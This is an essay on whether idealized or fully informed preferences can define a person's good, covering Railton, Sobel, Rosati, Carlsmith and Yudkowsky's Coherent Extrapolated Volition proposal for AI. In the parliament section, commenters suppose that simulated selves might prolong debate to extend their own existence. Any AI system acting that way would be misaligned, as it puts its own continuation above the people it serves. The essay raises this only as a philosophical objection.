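# Idealized Values: Can Coherent Preferences Be Extrapolated from Messy Ones?

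## How an informed self is supposed to show what is good for a person

In the philosophy of value, idealization means replacing a person's actual attitudes with those the person would have under better conditions, such as with more information or after calmer reflection. Philosophers use it mainly to explain personal good, which is what makes a life go well for the person living it, as distinct from what is morally right. It matters most to subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because of that person's attitudes. Subjectivists therefore have to explain how to treat attitudes that rest on mistakes.

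People's wants often rest on mistakes. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, 2013) describes a person who wants to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water. Drinking it would be disastrous for them, so a natural fix is to consider what they would want if they knew what the glass contained. A full-information account extends this fix to all such mistakes, so that a person's good depends on what they would want if they were fully and vividly informed and free of reasoning errors.

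In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered equating a person's future good with what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw where every available course would lead. John Rawls (1971) described the plan of life that someone would choose after reflecting carefully on all the relevant facts, and Richard Brandt (1979) developed a notion of "rational desire". The most discussed version of the idea is Peter Railton's from 1986, which he acknowledges owes a debt to Brandt. Philosophers still dispute whether the idea works. David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that one informed mind could compare all the lives open to a person. Joe Carlsmith, who calls the general approach idealizing subjectivism, doubts that any one procedure has a better claim than its rivals.

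### Railton's A and A+

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) tries to explain a person's good entirely in terms of natural facts about people and their surroundings. He starts by comparing ordinary wants to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of what sugar is like and how that person's body works. Similarly, a thing attracts someone because of facts about the thing, the person and the setting. Railton calls these underlying facts the reduction basis of the want. The facts are objective enough, but the wants they produce so often come from ignorance or confusion that merely wanting something does little to show that it is good for the person.

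Railton therefore adds a thought experiment. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and all the facts about A's body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history, including the laws of nature. The result is A+, who also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Railton stipulates nothing beyond this; in particular, A+ need not be kinder than A or have nobler aims. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, not what A+ wants for himself. A+ is thus an ideal advisor, the informed version of a person who says what the uninformed one should pursue. Critics usually quote the shorter version in Railton's companion paper, *Facts and Values* (1986, reprinted 2003), where a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" from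 such a standpoint.

In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick, which Lonnie cannot tell by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluid would soon make him feel better and even ease the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find the clear fluid. Even so, if he were to take Lonnie's place, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids rather than milk, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy that want.

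Railton holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts in the reduction basis: the state of Lonnie's body, his existing tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, and the effects of various drinks. These facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would favour the fluids, but his favouring them is not what makes them good for Lonnie. Railton compares an ideally informed observer who, knowing the physics, gives a one in five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physics explains the judgement, which has no effect on the uranium. In the same way, A+ indicates what is good for a person but does not make it good. Railton even suggests that a good enough theory of how desires vary with beliefs would let philosophers drop A+ from the account.

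Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of these objective interests. It is *intrinsically* good for A if it is in A's interest without reference to A's other interests. Because people differ, what is good for them can differ, and Railton accepts that some people's good might include things that others find repulsive. He would rather call such things morally bad or aesthetically worthless than insist that they could never be good for anyone.

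In a footnote, Railton considers whether A+ would have one definite answer to give. He sees no problem if A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, since A then has several equally good options. The harder problem is that the description of A+ might not determine what A+ would want at all. Railton hopes that people can already say how small changes in belief would change someone's wants, and that many small changes add up to A+. This depends on the order of learning making no difference in the end, and he admits that this is a big "if".

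Lonnie can also find the right drink without an informed self. Suppose he gives in, drinks the milk and feels much worse. He then sees a shop sign for 7-Up, which is at least familiar, and drinks two bottles. His mood lifts within hours, he drinks more that night, and by morning he is much better. On later trips, when he is ill, he chooses 7-Up, a local lime soda or the mineral water he once scorned. He develops a desire for clear drinks and an aversion to milk, though he may never learn the word "dehydration". Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism, by which people tend to keep the wants whose satisfaction turns out well.

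The mechanism lets objective interests explain some of what happens to people. Tad, another traveller in Lonnie's state, wants clear liquids from the start and perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Tad does better because his wants fit his interests better, whatever either man believes. Railton's general argument, for which he claims only a "breezy plausibility", is that creatures guided more by wants than by instincts would not have survived evolution if experience never brought their wants closer to their needs. He grants that this process is unreliable, that people can live out a normal life without noticing some of their most basic interests, and that cultures can instil wants that conflict with those interests. Stomach trouble is also a favourable case, because the feedback comes within a day. Railton extends the mechanism to choosing a career, where the feedback is slower and much harder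 to interpret.

### Why the informed self advises

The theory relies on A+'s advice to A because what A+ wants for himself may not be good for A. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who plans to see a film. He has good reason to look up the session times, but his fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. If A's good were whatever A+ wants for himself, checking the times would do the actual person no good, which is absurd. Railton makes the same point about information in general. A+ wants no more of it because he already has it all, but he could still want to want more if he were in A's position.

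Philosophers call this kind of error the conditional fallacy. The imagined condition changes the thing one set out to describe. Moving from what A+ wants to what A+ advises removes the obvious cases, and Fumagalli (2025) notes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that even Sobel has called the move "a step in the right direction". But other cases remain. In *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, Richard Chappell (2007) describes a person, A, whose strongest desire is never to decline mentally, and who would rather die than become stupider. A+ may well share this desire. For A+, being in A's condition would be a steep mental decline, so A+ would want to die there, even though A has not declined at all.

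Chappell's preferred fix is to ask A+ what he wants on the supposition that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. A+ still uses everything he knows, but must not count himself as knowing it. That looks like the right fix, and Chappell points out that children at play compartmentalize this way every day. Railton had already warned that idealizing a person might disturb the interests one is trying to detect, much as a survey can alter the opinions it samples.

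### Can the advice be justified, and does it bind?

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, regards Railton's analysis as the best developed of its kind but thinks it fails. He first objects that it gives no standard by which A+ decides what A should want. If John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, that shows what John's goals are but not what is good for the neighbour. Making A+ benevolent would supply a standard, but being benevolent means aiming at someone's well-being, which is the notion under analysis. Shemmer therefore imposes a weaker requirement, based on respect for A's autonomy: A+ may want A to have a desire only if A could rationally adopt it on hearing that A+ wants this. That requires a justification that A, or someone A has reason to trust, could in principle follow.

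Advice not to drink petrol that A believes is gin passes the test, because somebody could show A the evidence, and A would rather not die. Advice to choose vanilla ice cream fails if A has only ever eaten chocolate and A+ has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla caused A+'s preference, but A+ has no argument to offer A, because nothing connects vanilla to a goal that A already has. Shemmer argues that A+ cannot appeal to A's desire for pleasure, since the theory was meant to explain what counts as pleasure or well-being in the first place. In his strongest example, A wants to see the new Bond film, sees it and hates every minute, even though it is a perfectly good action film. A drama would have delighted him, and almost anyone would say that it was better for him. Yet no information available beforehand would have given A a reason to change his mind, so A+ could not reasonably have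 wanted him to want the drama. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either Railton's analysis or the ordinary intuition.

A defender of Railton can answer much of this. A+ never communicates with A, and Railton's definition doesn't require that A could be persuaded. Shemmer adds that requirement, arguing that advice nobody could justify to A would be an imposition. But a hypothetical advisor imposes nothing; the thought experiment only identifies facts about A. Railton explicitly counts the ability to acquire new tastes among those facts, and A is already disposed to enjoy the drama before A+ has seen anything. Shemmer replies that preferences constitute a person's good, so if A has no preference for vanilla, nothing makes vanilla good for A. That begs the question against Railton, who holds that the underlying disposition is enough.

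The gap about standards is harder to close. Railton has A+ imagine being in A's place, which helps by turning a question about a neighbour into a question about oneself. But people bring their present tastes with them when they imagine a different life. Shemmer describes a gay man whose supposedly informed self has tried a heterosexual relationship, now feels disgust at the man's desires, and wants him to start losing them. Requiring A+ to have full information and skill in choosing means does not obviously rule this out. Railton concedes that A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set his own desires aside entirely. He says the account needs a "perturbation theory" to correct for this, but does not supply one.

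In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) challenges Railton's analysis on intrinsic goods. Lonnie's case is easy to explain because clear fluids are good for him as a means to health. Zhuang's David is also miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If listening to music is intrinsically good for David, then David-Plus would want him to go to the festival. Zhuang sees three possible explanations for why David-Plus would want this and finds each unacceptable.

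Zhuang poses a trilemma about who can tell what is good for David. If only David-Plus can tell, Zhuang argues, David's good rests on unexplained personal desires, in effect on what David thinks is good for him, which makes the account circular. If observers can tell from David's present state because he is already a fan of music, his good depends on his present desires, but Railton's realism requires a value independent of David's mind. People who have never heard music can also have an interest in it. If observers can tell that David *would* be a fan if fully informed, it is unclear why the enthusiasm of that imaginary David should give a reason to the actual one, who may feel nothing for music. Zhuang accepts that the same trilemma applies to health. He says Lonnie's case seems clear only because readers share Lonnie's interest in being well and guess correctly.

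Two of these possible problems seem answerable. The charge of circularity rests on confusing a definition of a person's good, which states what makes something good for David, with an estimate, which is someone's more or less reliable finding about which things are good for him. Railton offers a definition, and it can be true even if observers don't know what is good for David. The definition also isn't circular, because wanting music is a different state from judging that music is good for you. Zhuang himself interprets Railton's independence requirement as independence from people's *opinions*. Facts about David's psychology meet that requirement, just as his weight does, even though both are facts about him.

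The remaining possibility concerns normative authority, which a verdict has when a person has reason to follow it. Railton offers only a partial answer here. He held that a person's good must be able to engage that person, and that a conception of it without such a link would be "intolerably alienated" (quoted in Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*). So David-Plus should not send David to the festival merely because David-Plus loves music, since David himself must be able to respond to it. Railton adds that when people learn that their informed selves would not support a desire, they usually feel that this counts against acting on it, though he allows that the effect may be "merely psychological".

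Chappell asks whether it is enough for information to have a merely psychological effect on A+'s desires. If A+ has only A's ultimate aims, then A+ only works out how to achieve them, and it is unclear why anyone needs him. If information can give A+ new ultimate aims, it matters how those aims arose. Suppose that learning every fact about snails happened to make creatures like us want to count blades of grass. Chappell thinks that this desire would show a bug in human psychology and would give no one a reason to act on it. One of Chappell's commenters replies that a defender could accept the odd result while doubting that people are really built that way, or could say that A+ would know where the desire came from and want to be rid of it. The second reply is better, but it assumes that A+ cares where desires come from, which full information does not guarantee.

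### The same idea as a goal for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), proposed a closely related idea as a goal for advanced AI. CEV is what people would wish if they knew more and had reflected further, and the AI would act on those wishes where different people's wishes agree. In his simplest case, which resembles the glass of bleach, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists Railton's theory among the closest antecedents, and separates the claim that extrapolation captures what "right" means from the proposal to build an AI around it. Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish CEV from Railton's theory, which defines a person's good and so needs a clear and plausible answer in every case. They treat CEV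 applied to one person as a technique by which an AI could estimate, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to that person, so it can tolerate errors that would refute a definition. Because an AI would also act on the estimate, Yudkowsky asks for caution. The harder it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, the less it should justify positive action, though it may still count as a warning. An AI that finds people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate should stop rather than guess.

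## Can one informed self compare every life a person might lead?

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare two drinks, and knowing about the dehydration is enough for that. Choosing a career, a marriage or a religion is harder, because each option is a whole way of living that would change the person who took it up. Railton's account covers these choices too, so A+ has to know what every life open to A would be like and then say which one A should pursue. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that no informed version of A could do this and calls the approach "unworkable". He also challenges consequentialist moral theories, which usually work out how well each person's life goes and then combine the results. Sobel thinks critics have concentrated on the combining, when the first step is at least as doubtful.

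His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a full-information account, the best life for a person is the one that an informed version of that person would favour after accurately comparing all the lives available.
2. Nobody can accurately judge certain lives without having lived them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as it would have been without the first.
4. Amnesia between lives would get around this, but someone who then recovered all the memories would still not be a reliable judge.
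5. So no informed version of a person can make the comparison, and the account fails.

### How the advisor could learn what a life is like

Suppose Ruth, who is twenty-five and half believes in God, is deciding whether to enter a convent or keep her secular life. Ruth-Plus has to learn what both lives would be like for her.

Ruth-Plus could start from a complete description of each life. Sobel objects that some experiences give information that nobody can get any other way. Ruth-Plus might have every fact about both lives, down to the brain states, and still not know what it is like to pray for thirty years believing that someone is listening. Railton gives A+ unlimited imagination, which a defender might say fills the gap. But if Ruth-Plus imagines a life of faith so well that nothing is missing, she has in effect lived it, and that may affect how she sees the other life. Anton Tupa, who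 defended a desire-based theory in a 2006 dissertation, denies that knowing what a life is like matters much for evaluating it. He thinks facts that one can state are enough. That seems right about bleach, but it is harder to accept for Ruth, since much of what is good or bad about the convent is how it would feel to be there.

Ruth-Plus could instead live the lives one after the other. Say she lives fifty secular years and then enters the convent. A nun who remembers a long and mostly happy life without God is more like a late convert than like the nun Ruth would have been. Reversing the order doesn't help, because Ruth-Plus would then experience secular life as life after losing her faith. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives a simpler example of the same problem. If 1963 falls within every life a person might lead, the news of Kennedy's assassination will properly shock someone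 who lives them all only once. Don Loeb (1995) adds that repetition itself may leave the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent.

Sobel thinks amnesia is the most promising fix. Ruth-Plus lives the secular life, forgets it, lives the convent life with no memory of anything else, and recovers all her memories at the end. Each life feels just as it would have felt to Ruth, and Ruth-Plus doesn't get bored. But Sobel argues that suddenly remembering a life, from a very different evaluative perspective, may be quite unlike living it. Once her memories return, Ruth-Plus remembers both certainty and doubt, and she must now have some view about God herself. If she doesn't believe, she may remember how her prayers felt without being moved by them, much as people remember being in love with someone they no longer care for. If she does believe, her happy secular decades may look like wasted time.

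Sobel also worries that the process would drive the advisor mad. A defender can stipulate that she stays sane, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that anyone similar enough to Ruth to set the standard for her good may break down, leaving no suitable advisor. This still looks like Sobel's weakest objection, because Railton has already given A+ unlimited powers of thought. Enabling Ruth's mind to hold thousands of lifetimes changes it much more than keeping it calm while it does so, and someone who accepts the first change has little reason to reject the second.

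### Whether any viewpoint is left to judge from

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that even an advisor who had all this information would have a standpoint from which to choose. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates the point with ice cream. Choosing between licorice and peach is easy partly because eating one of them doesn't change your tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person, and an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

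Shemmer treats this and Sobel's argument as one. A fully informed advisor would have to occupy conflicting perspectives at once, which is impossible, and he thinks this defeats the view as usually stated. Norlin is less convinced. He thinks Rosati shows that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, but doesn't prove that one couldn't exist.

Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that an advisor with enough memory can appreciate conflicting viewpoints. This is clearly true up to a point, since adults can remember how much a childhood quarrel mattered without caring about it now. But even if Ruth-Plus remembers how much the convent mattered, she still has to decide how much it should count, and she needs some values of her own to do that.

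Campbell's reply is more detailed and gives the advisor an easier job. His advisor uses the amnesia method and can re-enter any life as often as she likes. She compares lives two at a time and reports only which was more satisfying to live. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one for a tie and none for a loss. This scoring handles near-ties. The advisor may be unable to tell whether life X was more satisfying than life Y, or Y than Z, and still be sure that X beats Z. With only these three lives, X scores three, Y two and Z one, a sensible order even though two of the three comparisons were ties. Campbell wants a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise.

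He expects all competent advisors to agree on it, because how satisfying a life felt is a fact about that life. He suggests that even a lab rat pressing levers might manage the comparison. He concedes that nobody could fully appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's in causing it at once. But nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry at once either, and people still know which they prefer.

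I think that is the right answer to the demand for simultaneous appreciation, which was too strong.

It doesn't rescue Railton from Rosati's objection, though. Campbell ranks lives only by how satisfying they are to the person living them, and he allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, which that person's informed self might be horrified to recommend. Ruth-Plus has to weigh satisfaction against everything else Ruth could care about, and a nun and an atheist would weigh it differently. Campbell says that the demand for a standpoint applies better to judgements that determine value, as in Railton's account, than to reports of satisfaction.

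*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* proposes instead that we judge a life by how the person feels about it while leading it, rather than by her preferences between that life and another. This removes the need for a neutral Ruth-Plus. But Ruth might be wholeheartedly glad of whichever life she led, and someone would still have to say in which she was gladder.

### Advice that changes with age, and advice to die

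Ruth's outlook at twenty-five also differs from her outlook at sixty, and the informed versions of her at those ages may give conflicting advice. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Muehlhauser and crazy88 find problems with each of the obvious responses. Privileging one age seems ad hoc. Combining the advice requires weighing the younger Ruth's against the older Ruth's, and any weighting is about as hard to justify as one between two different people. All the informed Ruths might agree, but that needs an argument. Campbell notes that choosing the most experienced Ruth makes things worse, because a young woman could become any of an enormous number of older women. Ruth would be a different old woman after a life in the convent than after a secular one.

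A commenter on Muehlhauser and crazy88's essay replies that a theory of what is good for someone needn't be more precise than its subject. Giving a definite yes or no for every pile of sand would count against a theory of heaps. So perhaps neither life is better for Ruth when the informed Ruths are split. Railton could probably accept that in some cases, but such splits are most likely over the largest choices people make, where an informed advisor seemed most useful. The objection may therefore make the account much less informative without refuting it.

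Sobel's remaining worry is that the advisor, having known far better lives, might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare this to how people might see their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The loss might seem so terrible to them that they couldn't judge fairly whether the remaining life was worth living.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he suspects the harsh verdict comes from loss aversion, in which a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can use loss aversion to give people circular preferences, so any procedure that aims at coherent preferences has to judge outcomes rather than gains and losses. An advisor who did this would not see Ruth's life as a huge loss and, with an accurate model of Ruth, would also know which improvements would delight her. This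 deals with the bias that Sobel describes. An unbiased advisor might still sometimes recommend death, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept that death can sometimes be good for a person.

Another commenter thinks the obvious advice would be to raise Ruth to the advisor's level. That helps only if Ruth can reach that level, and Railton's advisor has to work with her actual circumstances.

### Why the actual person should listen

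Each of these repairs makes the advisor less like Ruth, which leads to Rosati's other argument. Like Railton, she holds that a person's good must be able to engage that person, but she argues that full-information accounts fail this test. Norlin describes someone who freely points out friends' faults. The advisor has to empathize with the friends to grasp how much this hurts them. But if the actual person has no empathy, he may not care what the advisor wants, just as a chocolate-hater has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants him to. Such a person could say, in a phrase of Rosati's that Shemmer quotes, that the informed self is "not really her". Rosati also worries that becoming fully informed might give the advisor traits that nobody should defer to.

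She hedges the point by allowing that the informed self needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense. People can grant its reactions normative authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made them want a better-informed view. Ruth wants advice because she is afraid of wasting her life, and an advisor who addressed that fear could have some authority over her even if they had little else in common. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them.

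Beaulieu defends the advisor's authority more directly. Rosati argued that a full-information account identifies a person with their current motivations, and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu answers that people's current motivations already include their ideals. Someone who is cold to others but wishes to be kinder has a motive the advisor can draw on. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover someone who is cold and content to stay that way.

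Beaulieu's other claim, that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial, is harder to defend. If they are beneficial because the advisor approves of them, the defence is circular. If they are beneficial by some independent standard, the account relies on that standard where it was supposed to rely on the advisor. The best option is probably to judge the changes by Ruth's present standards, since she presumably wants to lose her false beliefs. But Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. He wants his actual self to convert too, but his actual self has no good reason to. Ruth-Plus could end up in the same position after her years in the convent, and Ruth could reasonably ignore her.

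### Settling for less than full information

Many of these problems arise only because the advisor has to know everything. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't affect more limited views, such as one on which the advisor knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, likewise suggests that a more modest information requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. But he rejects the appeal to hypothetical informed desires and defends the simple theory, on which well-being consists in getting what one actually desires.

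A modest requirement handles the easy cases well. Lonnie needs to know that he is dehydrated, which he can learn without having lived as a monk. It is harder to decide what information to include in general. Loeb considers limiting the advisor to the science of the person's own day but objects that this would make the person's good implausibly relative. A medieval patient's treatment could be bad for him even though nobody alive at the time could have known it. One could include all facts about causes and effects, whether or not anyone knew them at the time, and exclude only the experience of living other lives. That would cover the patient and Lonnie. Ruth could learn how each life tends to affect people like her, but if Sobel is right that the value of some lives can be known only by living them, she would still lack what she most needs to know.

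### A parliament instead of one advisor

Muehlhauser and crazy88, who are interested in CEV applied to one person, replace the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Ruth, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and appoint some of them to the parliament, where they would vote and trade with one another. One member might have spent her life in the convent, and another might never have entered one. No member has to live both lives, so the proposal doesn't require amnesia, and voting combines the members' views into one answer. Yudkowsky calls the parliament the best model yet offered. He thinks it can't have too many members, and that the only limit is how many the available hardware can model.

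The paper lists several remaining problems with the parliament. No member has the experience to compare their own life with all the others, so members may overrate or underrate parts of it. The paper also leaves open whether the parliament does anything to answer the better-off-dead objection. If most of Ruth's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could leave the vote to insane members. Accurate simulations of Ruth might also be owed moral consideration. Commenters add that members might act in their own interest, for example by dragging out the debate to prolong their existence. One asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept it as the final answer to conflicts between persons.

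The most serious question seems to be who gets a seat in the parliament. If most members come from paths that include the convent, they will probably advise Ruth to enter it, and a different selection could reverse that advice. Muehlhauser and crazy88 want only an estimate of Ruth's good, but if no fact determines which selection is right, it is unclear what the parliament is estimating. The parliament looks more useful for catching large mistakes, such as drinking bleach, which almost any selection of Ruths would vote against.

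Yudkowsky also questions whether having led a life makes someone the right judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that predictable enthusiasm as a reason to give it to him. He would rather have the AI model how he would judge possible futures by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he would acquire later. Such an AI would study an abstract model of Ruth's possible lives without living any of them, so it would have nothing to forget or recover.

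This is probably the strongest reply to Sobel, because it denies that the advisor must share each life's enthusiasms to judge it. Yudkowsky admits that it moves the difficulty elsewhere. Someone still has to work out how the AI could care about Ruth's future selves without just adopting their impulses, and how it could value conscious experiences without having any. The AI would also have to distinguish acquired desires like a love of music, which most people would want an advisor to count, from those like a love of heroin, which they would want it to discount. Ruth's current values may not determine which of the two faith resembles, and a devout friend and an atheist friend might disagree about it.

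## Which procedure turns conflicting wants into coherent values?

If Ruth's present values don't settle how an advisor should treat faith, someone has to decide how to idealize her. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why a subjectivist should idealize anyone. People maintain a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a well-maintained watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and nobody would have this reason to fix the watch. Subjectivists hold that people's attitudes make things good for them, so it is unclear what idealizing those attitudes would correct.

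Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. If they rely on people's actual desires, they stay consistent with their theory but get hopeless answers about what is good for people. If they rely on informed desires, the answers improve, but anyone who switches for that reason seems to be judging the answers by some standard other than desire. He makes an exception for subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary notion of value. This exception is large because many prominent subjectivists, including Railton and Brandt, present their theories as revisions of this kind.

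Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that idealizing corrects people's picture of their options. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers have him cleanse his palate between flavours, keep him equally hungry throughout, and vary the order in case leftover toothpaste spoils the first spoonful. They can do this without any idea which flavour should win. The precautions give him an accurate impression of each flavour, and what a flavour is like doesn't depend on his preference. Similarly, information gives people an accurate forecast of what an option would be like. A desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for the option as they imagine it rather than as it is.

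This seems to answer the watch example, since the independent thing that idealization tracks is a fact about the option, with no value built in. Sobel also doubts that anyone rigging a theory to match their intuitions would choose one whose verdicts are so hard to work out. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply is consistent with his 1994 attack on the single informed advisor. There too he took accurate forecasts to be the point of idealizing, but he argued that no advisor could have them for every option. He leaves that problem open, but he still defends subjectivism and thinks informed-desire accounts are the most plausible theories of well-being available.

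Accurate forecasts don't help much, however, when someone sees the options clearly and still wants incompatible things.

### Mistakes about facts and conflicts between wants

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values is mostly about such conflicts. He defines idealizing subjectivism as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The attitudes might be desires, judgements, commitments or plans. Something valuable relative to a person gives that person reasons to act, though it may give nobody else any. "And because" excludes the view that informed people would simply notice a value that exists regardless of their attitudes. It also distinguishes idealizing subjectivism from Railton's view, on which A+ only indicates what is good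 for A.

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view, which had been something like his best guess about the nature of value. It doesn't require values that exist whether or not anyone cares about them. It fits David Hume's idea that facts can show people how to get what they want but not what to want for its own sake, and it keeps value connected to what moves people to act. It also allows people to be wrong about what is valuable to them. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way.

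Alfred's mistake is easy to fix. He wants to make a conscious animal happy, and taking a robot to the park doesn't do that, so information can correct him without changing his aim. Harriet's case is harder because she has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't have it. Denny knows that a $10,000 donation to a malaria charity would save several lives on average, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. He would donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. Neither Harriet nor Denny needs to have a false belief. Carlsmith sometimes wonders whether people find idealization appealing because they mistake it for the familiar task of correcting errors like Alfred's, when it mostly involves settling conflicts like Harriet's.

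Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot that holds its goal. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent while checking that the goal stayed the same. But they wouldn't need to idealize Clippy to learn what it values, because they could read the slot. He assumes that people have no such slot, though he allows that some may dispute this. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought are a "jumbled, interconnected mess", and idealization has to turn that mess into something that can serve as Clippy's goal does. On this view, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can judge a procedure by whether it preserves them.

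### Three ways out of a circle

Carlsmith's example of Francene shows how much a procedure might have to resolve. She prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays to trade tickets accordingly. Carlsmith gives no prices, so suppose each trade costs $1 and Francene starts with a ticket to New York. She pays $1 to swap it for Los Angeles, another to swap that for San Francisco, and a third to get back to New York, so she has spent $3 to end up with the ticket she started with.

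Giving up any one of the three preferences ends the loss. The table shows what happens if she gives one up, keeps the other two, and then gets the same offers in the same order.

| Preference she gives up | Her new ranking, best first | Ticket she ends with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles | New York | $0 |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco | Los Angeles | $1 |
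| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York | San Francisco | $2 |

All three rankings are coherent, and each puts a different city first. Cost doesn't determine which one Francene should adopt either, because if she had started with a ticket to Los Angeles, the ranking with Los Angeles first would have been the free one. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would put New York first, but this doesn't follow from the requirement that her preferences be coherent.

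In a February 2023 essay, Carlsmith makes nearly the same three-way comparison with options labelled A, B and C. Philosophers often use the threat of losing money in a circle, called a money pump, to argue that everyone should have coherent preferences. Carlsmith used to like this argument a lot and now likes it less. The person cared about each preference in the circle, so she may mind giving one up more than losing a few dollars. She might also keep all three and protect herself by picking one ticket and sticking with it, if she sees that she will have access to every ticket.

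### Who decides how to idealize?

Someone could also end Francene's conflict by rewiring her brain so that she wanted only to eat bricks, but that shouldn't count as finding out what she values. Carlsmith considers three ways to separate good procedures from bad ones: by a standard independent of the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by the attitudes they would have after idealization.

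Full information is the best candidate for an independent standard, because people who know everything can't put off a decision in case they learn something new. But a person who knew everything would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal. He says it is kind of like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". Ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a terrible mistake.

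The problem is whether to trust the process that produced galaxy Joe. It may not matter whether he is still the same person. Joe would agree with galaxy Joe after going through the process, but people also tend to agree with their brainwashers afterwards, so his agreement doesn't show that the process is good. Carlsmith adds that one could also start with a dog and end up with a galaxy-sized mind, and it would be odd to ask that mind whether to euthanize the dog.

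The difficulty also arises with ordinary books. Suppose an altruist learns that a novel would turn her into an egoist, even though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If she has to know everything, she presumably has to read it. She might call its effect brainwashing before reading it but would call it insight afterwards. One possible test is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as a pattern of pixels that can convince people of anything. But the novel may persuade her because of its content. The test also counts against some ordinary attachments, since people who love their home town would often have loved another one if they had grown up there.

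If she had read other books first, the novel might not have converted her. Railton hoped that the order of learning would make no difference in the end, but Carlsmith thinks it might. Even if it didn't, Hume's point would still apply. If knowing some of the facts can't tell people what to want for its own sake, neither can knowing all of them. Harriet could know everything about her co-worker and still have both desires. A defender could add that she should judge with more empathy, or when calm, but would then have to explain why calm judgement is better than heated judgement. Even reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit, requires a decision about how much simplicity should count against intuition. Scientists can defend a preference for simple theories if such theories tend to be true, but subjectivists can't use this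 defence because they recognise no independent truth about value.

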